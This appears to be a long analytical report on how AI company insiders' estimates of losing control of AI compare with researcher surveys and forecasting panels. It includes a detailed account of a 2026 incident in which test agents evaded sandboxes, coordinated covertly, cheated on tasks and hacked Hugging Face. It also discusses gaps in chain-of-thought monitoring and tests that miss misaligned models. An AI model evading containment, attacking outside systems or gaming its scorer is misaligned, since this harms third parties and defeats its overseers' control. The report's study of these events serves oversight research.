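Even an employee with no stake in the answer will respond differently depending on the question. "How worried are you that AI will escape human control?" implies that the respondent is worried, unlike "How likely, if at all, is it that people will lose control of AI?" The answer options also matter. If a questionnaire offers 1%, 10%, 30%, 50% and 90%, someone without a firm opinion may assume the middle option is normal and choose 30%. If the options are 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 10%, the same person might choose 1%. Loose wording can also raise an estimate, as it did for one respondent to Rob Bensinger's 2021 survey.

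The order of questions can also affect the answers. An interviewer who brings up the Hugging Face attack before asking for a probability will put a frightening example in the researcher's mind, and may hear a higher estimate than an interviewer who first asks what AI has done for medicine.

Researchers can measure these effects by randomly splitting a sample in half and giving each half a different version of a question, but small samples limit what they can learn. With 100 employees in each half and answers near 50%, the standard error of the difference (a measure of how much it varies by chance) is about seven percentage points, so a ten-point gap between the two versions could easily be due to chance.

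The interviewer can also influence what interviewees say. People often prefer to agree with someone who has been pleasant to them for an hour, and an employee who knows that the interviewer fears AI may dwell on the frightening parts of their job. Palisade's aims are public, so participants in its films could guess which answers the film-makers would welcome. But an employee might instead become guarded if they expected the film-makers to use their most alarming sentence.

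AIWI, for example, reports that every insider it had spoken to supported publishing whistleblowing policies, as its own campaign demands. The insiders may well have meant it, since they would lose nothing by it. But it would be awkward to tell a whistleblower group that companies should keep such policies secret, and people who hold that view have little reason to contact one. AIWI did invite insiders who disagreed to get in touch.

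Declaring an interviewer's views, as Palisade does, helps readers but does not change the answers. A better design would use two interviewers with opposite public positions and assign employees to them at random. If the sceptic's interviewees gave much lower estimates, the difference would measure the interviewers' influence, which researchers can only suspect in other studies. An anonymous form without an interviewer would remove most of the social pressure, though respondents might still guess what its sponsor wanted.

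### Randomised response

Some employees won't trust a promise of anonymity, whoever makes it. Randomised response lets them answer a sensitive question without revealing their own position, even to the researcher. Each person privately tosses a coin, says yes if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails.

Suppose the question is "In the past year, have you kept a safety concern to yourself because you feared the consequences?" Nobody can tell whether a particular yes is a confession or the result of the coin. The researcher can still work out the share of the group for whom the true answer is yes, π, from the share who said yes, λ:

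λ = 0.5 + 0.5π, so π = 2λ − 1

If 65% say yes, about 50 percentage points come from people who tossed heads. The other 15 points come from the half who tossed tails, so the true share is about 30%.

The protection is only partial. In this example, 30 of every 65 people who say yes have kept a concern to themselves, so an employer who saw an employee's yes would raise its estimate of the chance that the employee had done so from 30% to about 46%. A no reveals more, because only someone who tossed tails and had nothing to admit should say it. The researcher must therefore word the question so that the risky answer is yes. That is easy for a question about hiding a concern, but harder for one about whether people will lose control of AI, because a yes might be awkward on a product team and a no might be awkward on a safety team.

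The coin also adds noise. With 200 respondents, the standard error is:

2 × √(0.65 × 0.35 / 200) ≈ 0.07

The standard error is about seven percentage points, so the usual 95% range runs from roughly 17% to 43%. If 200 people answered a direct question honestly, the standard error would be about three points. The coin method would need nearly 870 respondents to match that. The extra error can still be worth accepting, because people may lie when asked directly. If half of those with something to admit denied it, the direct question would give 15% instead of 30%, and a larger sample would narrow the range around the wrong figure without correcting it.

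Respondents also have to follow the instructions, and some people who toss heads dislike saying yes to something they haven't done. If one in ten of those who toss heads said no instead, the share saying yes would fall from 65% to 60% and the estimate from 30% to 20%. A trial question with a known answer, such as whether the person joined the company before a certain date, would show how often this happens.

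No published study of AI company staff appears to have used randomised response. AIWI's questionnaire and the confidential interview studies rely on promises of anonymity instead. Randomised response would suit a questionnaire that reached several hundred employees of one company, but it can't correct for the missing views of employees who never opened the questionnaire.

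## Insider estimates compared with large surveys of AI researchers

Nobody has yet asked a random sample of frontier company staff how likely people are to lose control of AI. The nearest substitutes are surveys of people who publish AI research. Most of these researchers work outside the frontier companies, but the organisers ask thousands of people the same questions and know whom they invited. The results can help show whether Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, is an outlier or whether much of the field would give a similar estimate.

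### How the AI Impacts surveys work

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran its Expert Survey on Progress in AI in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Katja Grace, who led all four rounds, describes the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. For the 2023 round, her team looked for contact details for everyone who had published at five large conferences or in one journal. It wrote to the about 20,000 researchers whose details it found, and 2,778 replied, a response rate of about 15%.

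The survey's sampling frame, the list from which participants are drawn, is more transparent than an interviewer's contacts because anyone can look up who published at those venues. But it leaves out researchers who don't publish. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that the survey team thinks frontier company staff are probably underrepresented in the latest round, because their employers publish less and less at these venues. The survey mostly describes researchers outside those companies.

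The 2023 invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. The team offered $50 and sent an advance notice and many reminders, hoping to bring in busy people with no strong opinion on the subject. It had also watched trial respondents take the survey while explaining aloud how they understood each question.

Each respondent sees a random subset of the questions. In 2023, about half were asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A quarter were asked the same question with a limit of 100 years. The remaining quarter were asked how likely it was that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause the same outcome. Because the groups are random, they should hold similar opinions, so a large difference between their answers probably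 comes from the wording.

All respondents also answered a separate question about how good or bad the long-run effects of very advanced AI would be. They divided 100% probability among five outcomes, the worst of which was "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example.

### A median that doubled

AI Impacts ran the latest round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio, the team wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, about 10%. Removing people invited by mistake left 1,580 respondents. On the general question, the median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Pooling all three wordings gives 1,489 answers with a mean of 18.2%. Of these, 51% were 10% or higher, and 26% were 25% or higher.

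*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) first reported the 2023 round, in which the 1,321 people who saw the general question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The median had doubled, while the mean had risen by about two percentage points.

The mean is the better guide to how much opinion changed. People estimating a small probability tend to pick round numbers such as 1%, 5% or 10%, so the median can stay at 5% for years and then jump. If just two in every hundred respondents in 2024 had answered 5% instead of 10%, the pooled median would have been below 10%. The response rate also fell from 15% to 10%, which may have changed who answered.

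Both figures summarize widely scattered answers. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania reports that the median answer in December 2024 was 10%, but about a quarter of researchers put the chance at 1% or less and another quarter at 25% or more. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything. The 2023 answers were just as scattered. Kauk (2026) calculates in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90% of them ranged from 0% to 70%.

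People quickly drop the result's qualifications when they repeat it. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes the median view as roughly a 10% chance that AI "kills us all" if development continues. The survey question also covered a future in which people survive but are disempowered, and it didn't ask respondents to assume that development continues. AI Impacts concedes that nobody knows how much of the 10% refers to literal extinction. Some respondents wrote in other disasters, which suggests that extinction's share may be low.

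Even if researchers agreed about the risk, that would not settle what to do about it. When the 2024 respondents were asked which global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current pace and 34% a slower pace.

### The question about human inability to control AI

The question about inability to control AI comes closest to loss of control as insiders describe it. The median answer was 10% in both 2022 and 2023, compared with 5% for the general question. In 2023 the mean answer was 19.4%, compared with 16.2% for the general question.

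The two estimates appear inconsistent, because human extinction from failing to control AI is one form of extinction caused by AI advances and so can't be the more likely of the two. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference in means, which is nearly three times its standard error, and the medians differed in the same direction in two rounds.

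One likely cause is that the control question suggests how a disaster could happen, while people asked about "future AI advances" have to think of a way themselves, and some may not think of any. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found the same effect in the early 1980s. They asked one group how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in the following year, and asked another group about an earthquake in California causing such a flood. The second group gave higher estimates, even though the first group's question also covered floods caused by a California earthquake.

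Respondents may also have read the control question as if the loss of control had already happened. A researcher might see a 40% chance that people will be unable to control advanced AI and, if that happens, a 25% chance of extinction or a similar outcome. Their answer to the question as written would be 10% (0.40 × 0.25), but it would be 25% if they assumed that control had already been lost.

For the December 2024 round, Portfolio reports results for the general question and for all three wordings combined, but not for the control question alone. If AI Impacts again gave the general wording to about half of the respondents, the other half averaged about 18% across the two remaining wordings. The general question's median rose to 10%, but without separate results for the control question, readers can't tell whether researchers have become more afraid of losing control in particular.

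In 2023, the median answer to the question with a 100-year deadline was 5%, the same as for the question without a deadline, and the mean of 14.4% was only slightly lower. Either respondents expected nearly all the danger to come within a century or they paid little attention to the deadline. The first explanation is reasonable, since one reader commenting on *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition* found it far-fetched that much of the risk lay more than 100 years away. A ten-year deadline would be a much stronger test of whether respondents took the deadline into account.

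### Dietterich's objection

AI Impacts invited Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, to take its survey in 2023, but he declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of them are written from the viewpoint of people who already fear AI, so asking them promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. For some questions, respondents must also assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task, which not every researcher accepts. He thinks almost any set of answers to such questions could support an alarming headline.

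AI Impacts points out that half of the respondents had to consider everyday dangers such as misinformation and inequality before any question mentioned extinction. It also notes that four differently worded questions all produced medians of 5% or 10%. But all four mention extinction, so the similar medians don't show what researchers would say if nobody had suggested extinction to them. The question with five outcomes is the best answer to Dietterich on this point because it offers good outcomes alongside the bad ones. It is also one of the questions that assume very advanced AI will exist.

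Wording makes a large difference elsewhere in the survey. In December 2024, respondents put an even chance on machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2098. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the gap in the 2023 round was more than 69 years. A machine that could do every task could also do every occupation, so at least one of these dates must be badly wrong.

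Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which researchers at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and sorted the replies by hand. Portfolio reports that only 3% named existential risk. This is good evidence that extinction is not what most AI researchers worry about first, but it is weak evidence of how likely they think extinction is, because someone who sees a 10% chance of catastrophe may still worry more about fake videos. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% were substantially or extremely concerned that AI could help spread false information, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals.

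It is also unclear whether people who write "5%" mean it. In a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, which organises forecasting tournaments and panels, some participants first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction were nearly a million times lower. AI Impacts replies that someone who really means 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%, and that people who have thought a lot about the subject give numbers similar to or slightly higher than everyone else's. The rounding argument is the stronger of the two. Still, because the estimates can change so much with the format of the question, they are rough impressions of danger, and small differences between them mean very little.

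### Who did not reply

Critics also suspect that frightened researchers are more likely to answer the survey. AI Impacts replies that 95% of the people who answered at least one question in 2023 reached the end, so hardly anyone left in protest when extinction came up. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. Even if all of them had been sceptics like Dietterich and would have answered 0%, the median would only have fallen to the answer now at roughly the 41st percentile, which is probably close to 5%.

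The best evidence comes from a question about how much thought respondents had given to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% called it a particular interest. Those who had thought about it little or very little are unlikely to have filled in the survey out of fear, yet their median was 5%, the same as everyone else's.

This is a good answer to the charge that activists produced the 5%. It is less useful against the opposite concern, that researchers who find the whole subject silly may recognise the survey or its authors and decline to take part. In 2024, AI Impacts gave people who declined a link where they could explain why. Twelve used it, and two of them said they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from such research. Twelve responses are far too few to support any estimate.

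The 2024 median of 10% remains less certain than the 2023 median of 5%. If researchers who would say at least 10% were twice as likely to reply as the others, they would make up 34% of those invited, rather than the 51% found among respondents, and the median would fall below 10%. Correcting for other biases would raise the figure. In 2023, people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates replied less often and gave higher estimates, so a fuller sample might have produced a higher figure.

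The survey's funding also raises suspicion, since Scientific American connects the survey to effective altruism, a movement that has come to treat AI as an existential threat. AI Impacts answers that funding from the movement is easy to get and that much of it goes to paying respondents, which would make little sense if the team wanted a biased sample.

### Familiarity and concern

Severin Field's 2025 questionnaire, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts how concerned they were about AI risk and, unlike AI Impacts, how familiar they were with particular ideas from AI safety. Of these experts, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation and resources. The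 experts fell roughly into two groups, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and one that saw it as an agent they might be unable to control.

The least concerned participants were also the least familiar with the concepts. Some sceptics would probably worry more if they read more. But people who aren't worried also have little reason to study the literature on a danger they don't believe in, and those who find its first few pages unconvincing will stop reading. The AI Impacts result also makes unfamiliarity look like a weaker explanation for the lack of concern, because respondents who had thought a great deal about smarter-than-human machines gave only slightly higher estimates than those who had hardly thought about them.

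Either way, the finding affects how to interpret insiders' estimates. Safety researchers at AI companies know these arguments well, while a typical conference author may be estimating the chance of something they have never seen explained. A safety researcher's higher estimate could come from better knowledge or from years spent among people who find the arguments persuasive.

### Experts and superforecasters

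The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament compared experts with superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate on earlier questions about world events. The two groups made forecasts, discussed them in teams and tried to persuade each other. The median expert on AI risk put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a disaster in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by the same date, the experts' median was 12%, four times their figure for extinction, and the superforecasters' was 2.1%.

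Months of discussion did little to bring the superforecasters' and experts' estimates closer. The superforecasters have the better forecasting record, but they earned it on questions that resolved within a year or two. Extinction by 2100 is a much longer-range question, with no past cases to learn from. The experts know more about AI, but many of them chose to work on its dangers because they were already worried.

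The institute now runs a standing panel on AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts predict far less progress than the leaders of AI companies do when they describe superintelligence as imminent. The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) recounts in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that OpenAI announced a solution to one of them on 8 September 2026, the day Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic.

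If the proof holds up, an event that the panel gave a 60% chance of happening within 15 years happened in the first year. This suggests that the company leaders judged the pace better, though one early success doesn't prove a 60% forecast wrong. Klainerman himself thinks such results establish much less than people claim, because finding proofs is far from inventing new theories or sustaining self-improvement without human help. Insiders who were right about the mathematics could still be wrong about the risk of losing control of AI.

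### The estimates in one table

Most of the numbers below answer different questions.

| Population | Event | Time limit | Condition | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI conference authors, 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI | None | None | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| AI conference authors, 2023 | The same | None | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI conference authors, 2023 | The same, caused by inability to control AI | None | None | Median 10%, mean 19.4% |
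| AI conference authors, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI | 100 years | None | Median 5%, mean 14.4% |
| Experts in the 2022 tournament | Human extinction from AI | By 2100 | None | Median 3% |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | Human extinction from AI | By 2100 | None | Median 0.38% |
| Panel of 272 experts, 2025 | More than a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or damage to democracy or privacy on the scale of a civilisation | By 2030 | No extra safeguards | Over 10% for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk |
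| Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI | None | The word "unimpeded" added | Mean 50.5% |
| People working on long-term AI risk, 2021 (Bensinger) | A drastically worse future because AI did not do what people wanted | None | None | Median 30% |
| Hubinger, Anthropic | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | None stated | More than 10% |
| Nanda, Google DeepMind | Human extinction caused by AI | None reported | None reported | At least 10% |
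| Irving, formerly OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Human extinction | None reported | None reported | About 50% |
| Coxon, formerly OpenAI and Anthropic | People lose control of AI | None stated | The current path continues | More than 50% |
| Christiano, formerly OpenAI | AI takeover | None for this figure | Developers take the fastest and easiest path | About 50% |

The panel of 272 looks the most alarmed about the near future largely because of how it defines catastrophe. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, $100 billion in losses is enough to qualify, and a very bad cyberattack could cost that much while leaving people fully in charge.

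Neel Nanda's estimate is closest in form to the AI Impacts question. He put extinction alone at 10% or more, and 51% of the surveyed researchers put at least 10% on extinction or disempowerment together. He is more worried than the typical researcher, but many share his level of concern. Geoffrey Irving's estimate of even odds puts him in the most worried quarter of the 2024 respondents. That is still within the survey's ordinary range, since more than 5% of respondents answered 70% or higher in 2023.

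### What a deadline does to a probability

Hubinger's "more than 10%" is a much stronger claim than the survey's median of 10%, because his estimate covers only the next decade and the survey's covers all future years. His estimate for all time must be at least as high as his estimate for the decade, and only part of the survey respondent's 10% falls within the next ten years.

How much stronger the claim is depends on how the risk is spread over time. If the danger were 10% in every decade, the chance of a disaster within a century would be:

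1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

The same assumption of constant risk turns a 10% chance over a century into about 1% per decade, a tenth of Hubinger's figure. But most people in this debate don't expect the risk to be constant. Many think the danger will peak when AI first surpasses people, and that either AI will then destroy them or the danger will pass. On that view, Hubinger's estimate for all time might be barely higher than his estimate for the decade.

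Two people can also give different risk estimates for the next decade while agreeing on how dangerous superhuman AI would be. If both think it would have a 15% chance of killing everyone soon after it arrived, an insider who is 80% sure it will arrive by 2036 would put the risk for the decade at 0.80 × 0.15, or 12%. A conference author who expects it around 2042 might give it a 30% chance of arriving by 2036, which makes the risk 4.5%. If both are 90% sure it will arrive eventually, their estimates with no deadline would be the same, 13.5%. Much of the apparent gap between insiders and the field could come from different expectations about when superhuman AI will arrive.

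News coverage can blur such deadlines. The body of the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) correctly gives Hubinger's time limit as the next decade. The summary at the top gives it as "this decade", which would end about six years sooner, and attributes the estimate to Anthropic researchers in general.

Attaching a condition to a question has a similar effect. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts saw a roughly 25% chance that two more of the eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress was rapid. With no condition attached, the median expert expected the number of authoritarian states among the largest economies to stay about the same. Survey respondents who expect governments to step in will lower their estimates. A reader of Hanania's article remarked that some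 of the optimistic forecasts surely allow for the chance that governments will ban or restrict the technology. Those forecasters may agree entirely with Coxon about what would happen on the current path.

### Explaining what remains

Even on comparable questions, insiders who speak publicly seem more worried than the average AI researcher, especially about the next ten years. Four explanations are plausible.

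The simplest explanation is that the survey is old. Researchers answered in December 2024, and most of the insiders spoke in September and October 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face. The mean on the general question rose by about two points between the last two rounds, so at that pace it would be a little above 20% by now. The attack could have made it rise faster. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a Cybernews poll of 103 researchers from early October 2026. In that poll, 30% thought it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, another 33% thought it somewhat plausible, and 8% thought it not at all plausible. The sample is small and "major risk" is vague, but the answers suggest that researchers don't generally dismiss the insiders' concerns.

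Insiders' estimates would deserve the most weight if they differed from the surveys because insiders can see unreleased systems. That access could explain the disagreement about dates, since people who watch the next model in training should be better at judging how soon the one after it will arrive. It is a weaker explanation for high estimates of the risk of extinction once advanced AI exists, because nobody has learned from an unreleased model what happens then. The advantage also lasts only a few months, by Buck Shlegeris's estimate, so if early access were the only difference, outside researchers should reach the same estimates soon after each release.

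Selection can produce high estimates even among people with no secret knowledge. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked people at a Harvard University event nearly the same question as AI Impacts. Before the event began, their mean answer was 50.5%, about the same as Irving's. As a group they had not worked on unreleased models, but they had chosen to spend an evening on AI risk. The study also attributes the high figure to the extra word "unimpeded", the multiple-choice format and the two years of progress since the 2023 survey. Even so, an audience gathered by interest in the subject can easily give estimates three times as high as the field's.

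Rob Bensinger's 2021 survey supports the same explanation. A commenter on *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* noted that three earlier anonymous surveys had all produced notably lower estimates on roughly similar questions. If people mainly hid their fears in public, anonymous surveys should all have produced high estimates. Bensinger's did because he asked people who worked on the long-term risks. This is some evidence against Coxon's view that the field is calm in public and frightened in private, though the surveys predate the current companies' boom and none of the earlier ones covered their executives.

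Company culture is harder to separate from the other factors. Field's interviews found that company researchers discuss self-improving AI regularly while academics can lose respect by raising it, so each group hears its own opinion repeated. Numbers spread this way too. In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, who used to work at Google, told the BBC that a 10% chance within a decade did not seem unreasonable to him, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. That is almost the same figure as Hubinger's, and Hinton added that nobody knows how to estimate it. Agreeing that a figure already in the news sounds reasonable supports it much less than arriving at it independently.

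Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models, and their median answer was also 10%. The middle 90% of the models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers'. Kauk thinks the models probably repeat what people have written, including the published surveys. If so, their agreement with the researchers isn't independent. Colleagues who read the same posts have the same problem to a lesser degree.

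When the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of human control before 2050, three mathematics professors said 60–80% and others called the evidence very weak. A third group said too little was known for an estimate, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. If a survey requires a percentage, people who think too little is known must either give a number anyway or not answer.

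Selection and differences in expected dates could together account for most of the gap, and access probably contributes to the differences in dates. The existing data don't allow a more exact breakdown. AI Impacts could help by publishing the answers of the frontier company staff who replied, if there are enough of them to stay anonymous. If they gave about the same probabilities as everyone else, selection would be the main reason the insiders in the news give high numbers. It would not be the main reason if staff who never speak in public were as worried as Hubinger.

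## Checking testimony against records and outside inspection

Surveys and interviews record what people believe about losing control of AI. Someone with access to a company's logs, messages and test results can often check whether an insider is right about that company. The best-documented case is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, because OpenAI published a detailed account of its own failures and let outside researchers read much of the evidence.

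### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several models could break into software. It ran them as agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet and away from one another. To measure the models' full ability, it left off some safeguards that customers' versions have. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages anyway, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data, and no person had directed them to.

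The agents were trying to pass the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed among themselves came from those 198. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many had already got the right answer by cheating, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to reject it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check for this, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

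The technical report from OpenAI shows how many chances the company had to notice:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to a test whose agents are using such a board; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken over an internal service, and shut it down |
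| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has attacked it |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | Another alert prompts OpenAI to investigate its own agents |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects them to the attack |

Daniel Kokotajlo told the New York City Council that OpenAI took days to find out that its agents were behind the break-in. He was right, since OpenAI discovered this nine days after the break-in began. One team had seen part of the problem nearly eight weeks before that discovery, but the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not understand what the message board meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings,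 and OpenAI admits to weaknesses in how it escalated them.

The record also supports insiders who complained of weak containment and a poor safety culture, as David Robinson did when he left OpenAI. OpenAI had automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, but did not run them on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

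OpenAI's oversight had gaps, but the same monitors already covered many of its largest training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents. The timeline also does not show that anyone skipped a safeguard to beat a competitor. An employee who says "we cut corners because of the race" is making a claim about motives, and proving it would take internal messages or minutes from the time of the decision.

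### What the outside investigators could verify

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt was then at Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models for their analysis.

OpenAI chose which records to share, so the investigators from METR and Redwood Research had to check whether it had left out anything important. At first they had about 285 transcripts of agents at work. They noted the gaps, and OpenAI supplied a broader set, which brought the total to about 1,300. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random from the agents' board and tried to trace each one to a transcript. If agents missing from the files had written a tenth of the messages, about ten of the 100 should have been untraceable. The investigators concluded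 that the agents in their files accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. Interviewers can rarely test the completeness of a staff member's account this way.

They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, who helped them understand how the company had put the records together. These conversations supplemented the evidence, whereas in most of the studies of insiders, such conversations are the only evidence.

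The transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days, so the investigators relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. They caught the model making mistakes and uncritically adopting the attackers' point of view, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. The investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. But they acknowledge that their concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of their judgment calls during editing. An outside inspector who depends on a company's goodwill faces a milder version of the pressure on its employees.

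The scope limited the investigation more than the redactions did. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data dated from 7 July or later. (Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives only the later period.) The investigators agreed to answer seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its response or whether similar incidents had happened before. So outsiders have confirmed how the agents behaved, but the account of the missed warnings comes from OpenAI. Its admissions are credible because a company has little reason to invent its own failures, but it may have left some out.

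### From this incident to permanent loss of control

Pistillo and colleagues class several incidents of 2026 as bounded loss of control, meaning that people could still end them. California's attorney general uses the term more freely. In a lawsuit against OpenAI, he alleges that the attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has ruled on this. If the case goes ahead, the state may be able to demand internal documents and question staff under oath, which would be a stronger check on both sides' claims than anything published so far.

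OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and says that today's models make loss-of-control incidents possible. Cotra went further in a personal essay for Planned Obsolescence, writing that it might be the last such warning the world gets. Although she saw the evidence first-hand, her claim is a forecast, and she kept it out of the joint report.

The attack is weak evidence about extinction. The agents were trying to get a passing score, and people were not an obstacle to that. Some agents refused to take part, and one called the others' conduct "clearly unethical". In later tests, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. Once staff understood what was happening, they could shut the systems down. By 25 July they had stopped all training and use of the main model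 involved.

OpenAI did not stop the attack on Hugging Face, because it discovered that its own agents were responsible only a week after the attack ended. The attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues do not know why so many ended then. When staff rebuilt the internal service in early July, they wiped the message board without realising its importance, and agents had built a new one by 8 July. Fixing one weakness therefore did not remove the behaviour, although the agents were not resisting a deliberate shutdown.

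For anyone worried about a takeover, the most relevant question is whether the agents would have done something much worse in other circumstances. That question was on METR's list of things to investigate after an incident, but it was outside the agreed scope. Readers who thought before July that companies could lose track of their agents should now be more confident of it. The incident should change estimates of the likelihood of human extinction much less, and mainly for readers who had thought that agents would never coordinate against their developers' wishes.

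### Setting testimony beside company documents

Jacob Coxon testified that AI now writes most of the code at these companies and that people don't check it very carefully. Anthropic's own figures confirm the first claim. For the second, Pistillo and colleagues quote a frontier company admitting that "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

They also collect figures on how much agent activity people look at. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand, so its agents must produce between 50 and 100 million. People review about 50 of them:

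50 / 50,000,000 = 0.0001%

This is an upper figure, because 50 out of 100 million would be half that. It broadly agrees with Coxon's testimony but measures something different, since an engineer can read a code change carefully without reading the transcript of the agent that wrote it. Reading one transcript in a million could be enough if the monitors rarely missed anything serious, but METR has tested the internal monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI for three weeks each and found several new vulnerabilities each time.

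OpenAI's statements about GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, support insiders on another point. The company has acknowledged that it is less able to monitor Astra, which fits The Information's report that the model reveals less of its thinking. Much of OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack consists of monitoring chains of thought, which it now requires whenever models of Astra's class use tools. OpenAI estimates that its monitors would have caught the July attack, but this may be too optimistic for an attack by Astra, because monitors would have less reasoning to check if the model writes less of it down.

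Anthropic rates the risk from misalignment in Claude Opus 5.5 as "low", while Evan Hubinger, who works there, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He could consistently hold both views, because the rating applies to one current model and his estimate covers every model that anyone builds before 2036. The employees who told Axios that their companies could not safely release their most capable internal models were also talking about systems other than the one Anthropic rated.

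The more serious doubt about a "low" rating is whether the tests behind it could have produced a higher one. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from models deliberately trained to be misaligned. Kokotajlo similarly told the council that the industry was poor at noticing misalignment. METR evaluated Opus 5.5 before its release, so the public does not depend on Anthropic's word alone, but outsiders who use the same kinds of test may miss the same problems.

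### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators used to arrive shortly before a model's release, too late to see what happened during its development. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a broader evaluation. Between mid-February and mid-March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study the risks from agents they used internally. After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's.

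Anthropic announced the first such arrangement on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees have company equipment, desks and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can remove only certain kinds of information, and METR can tell readers whether it thinks a removal was justified.

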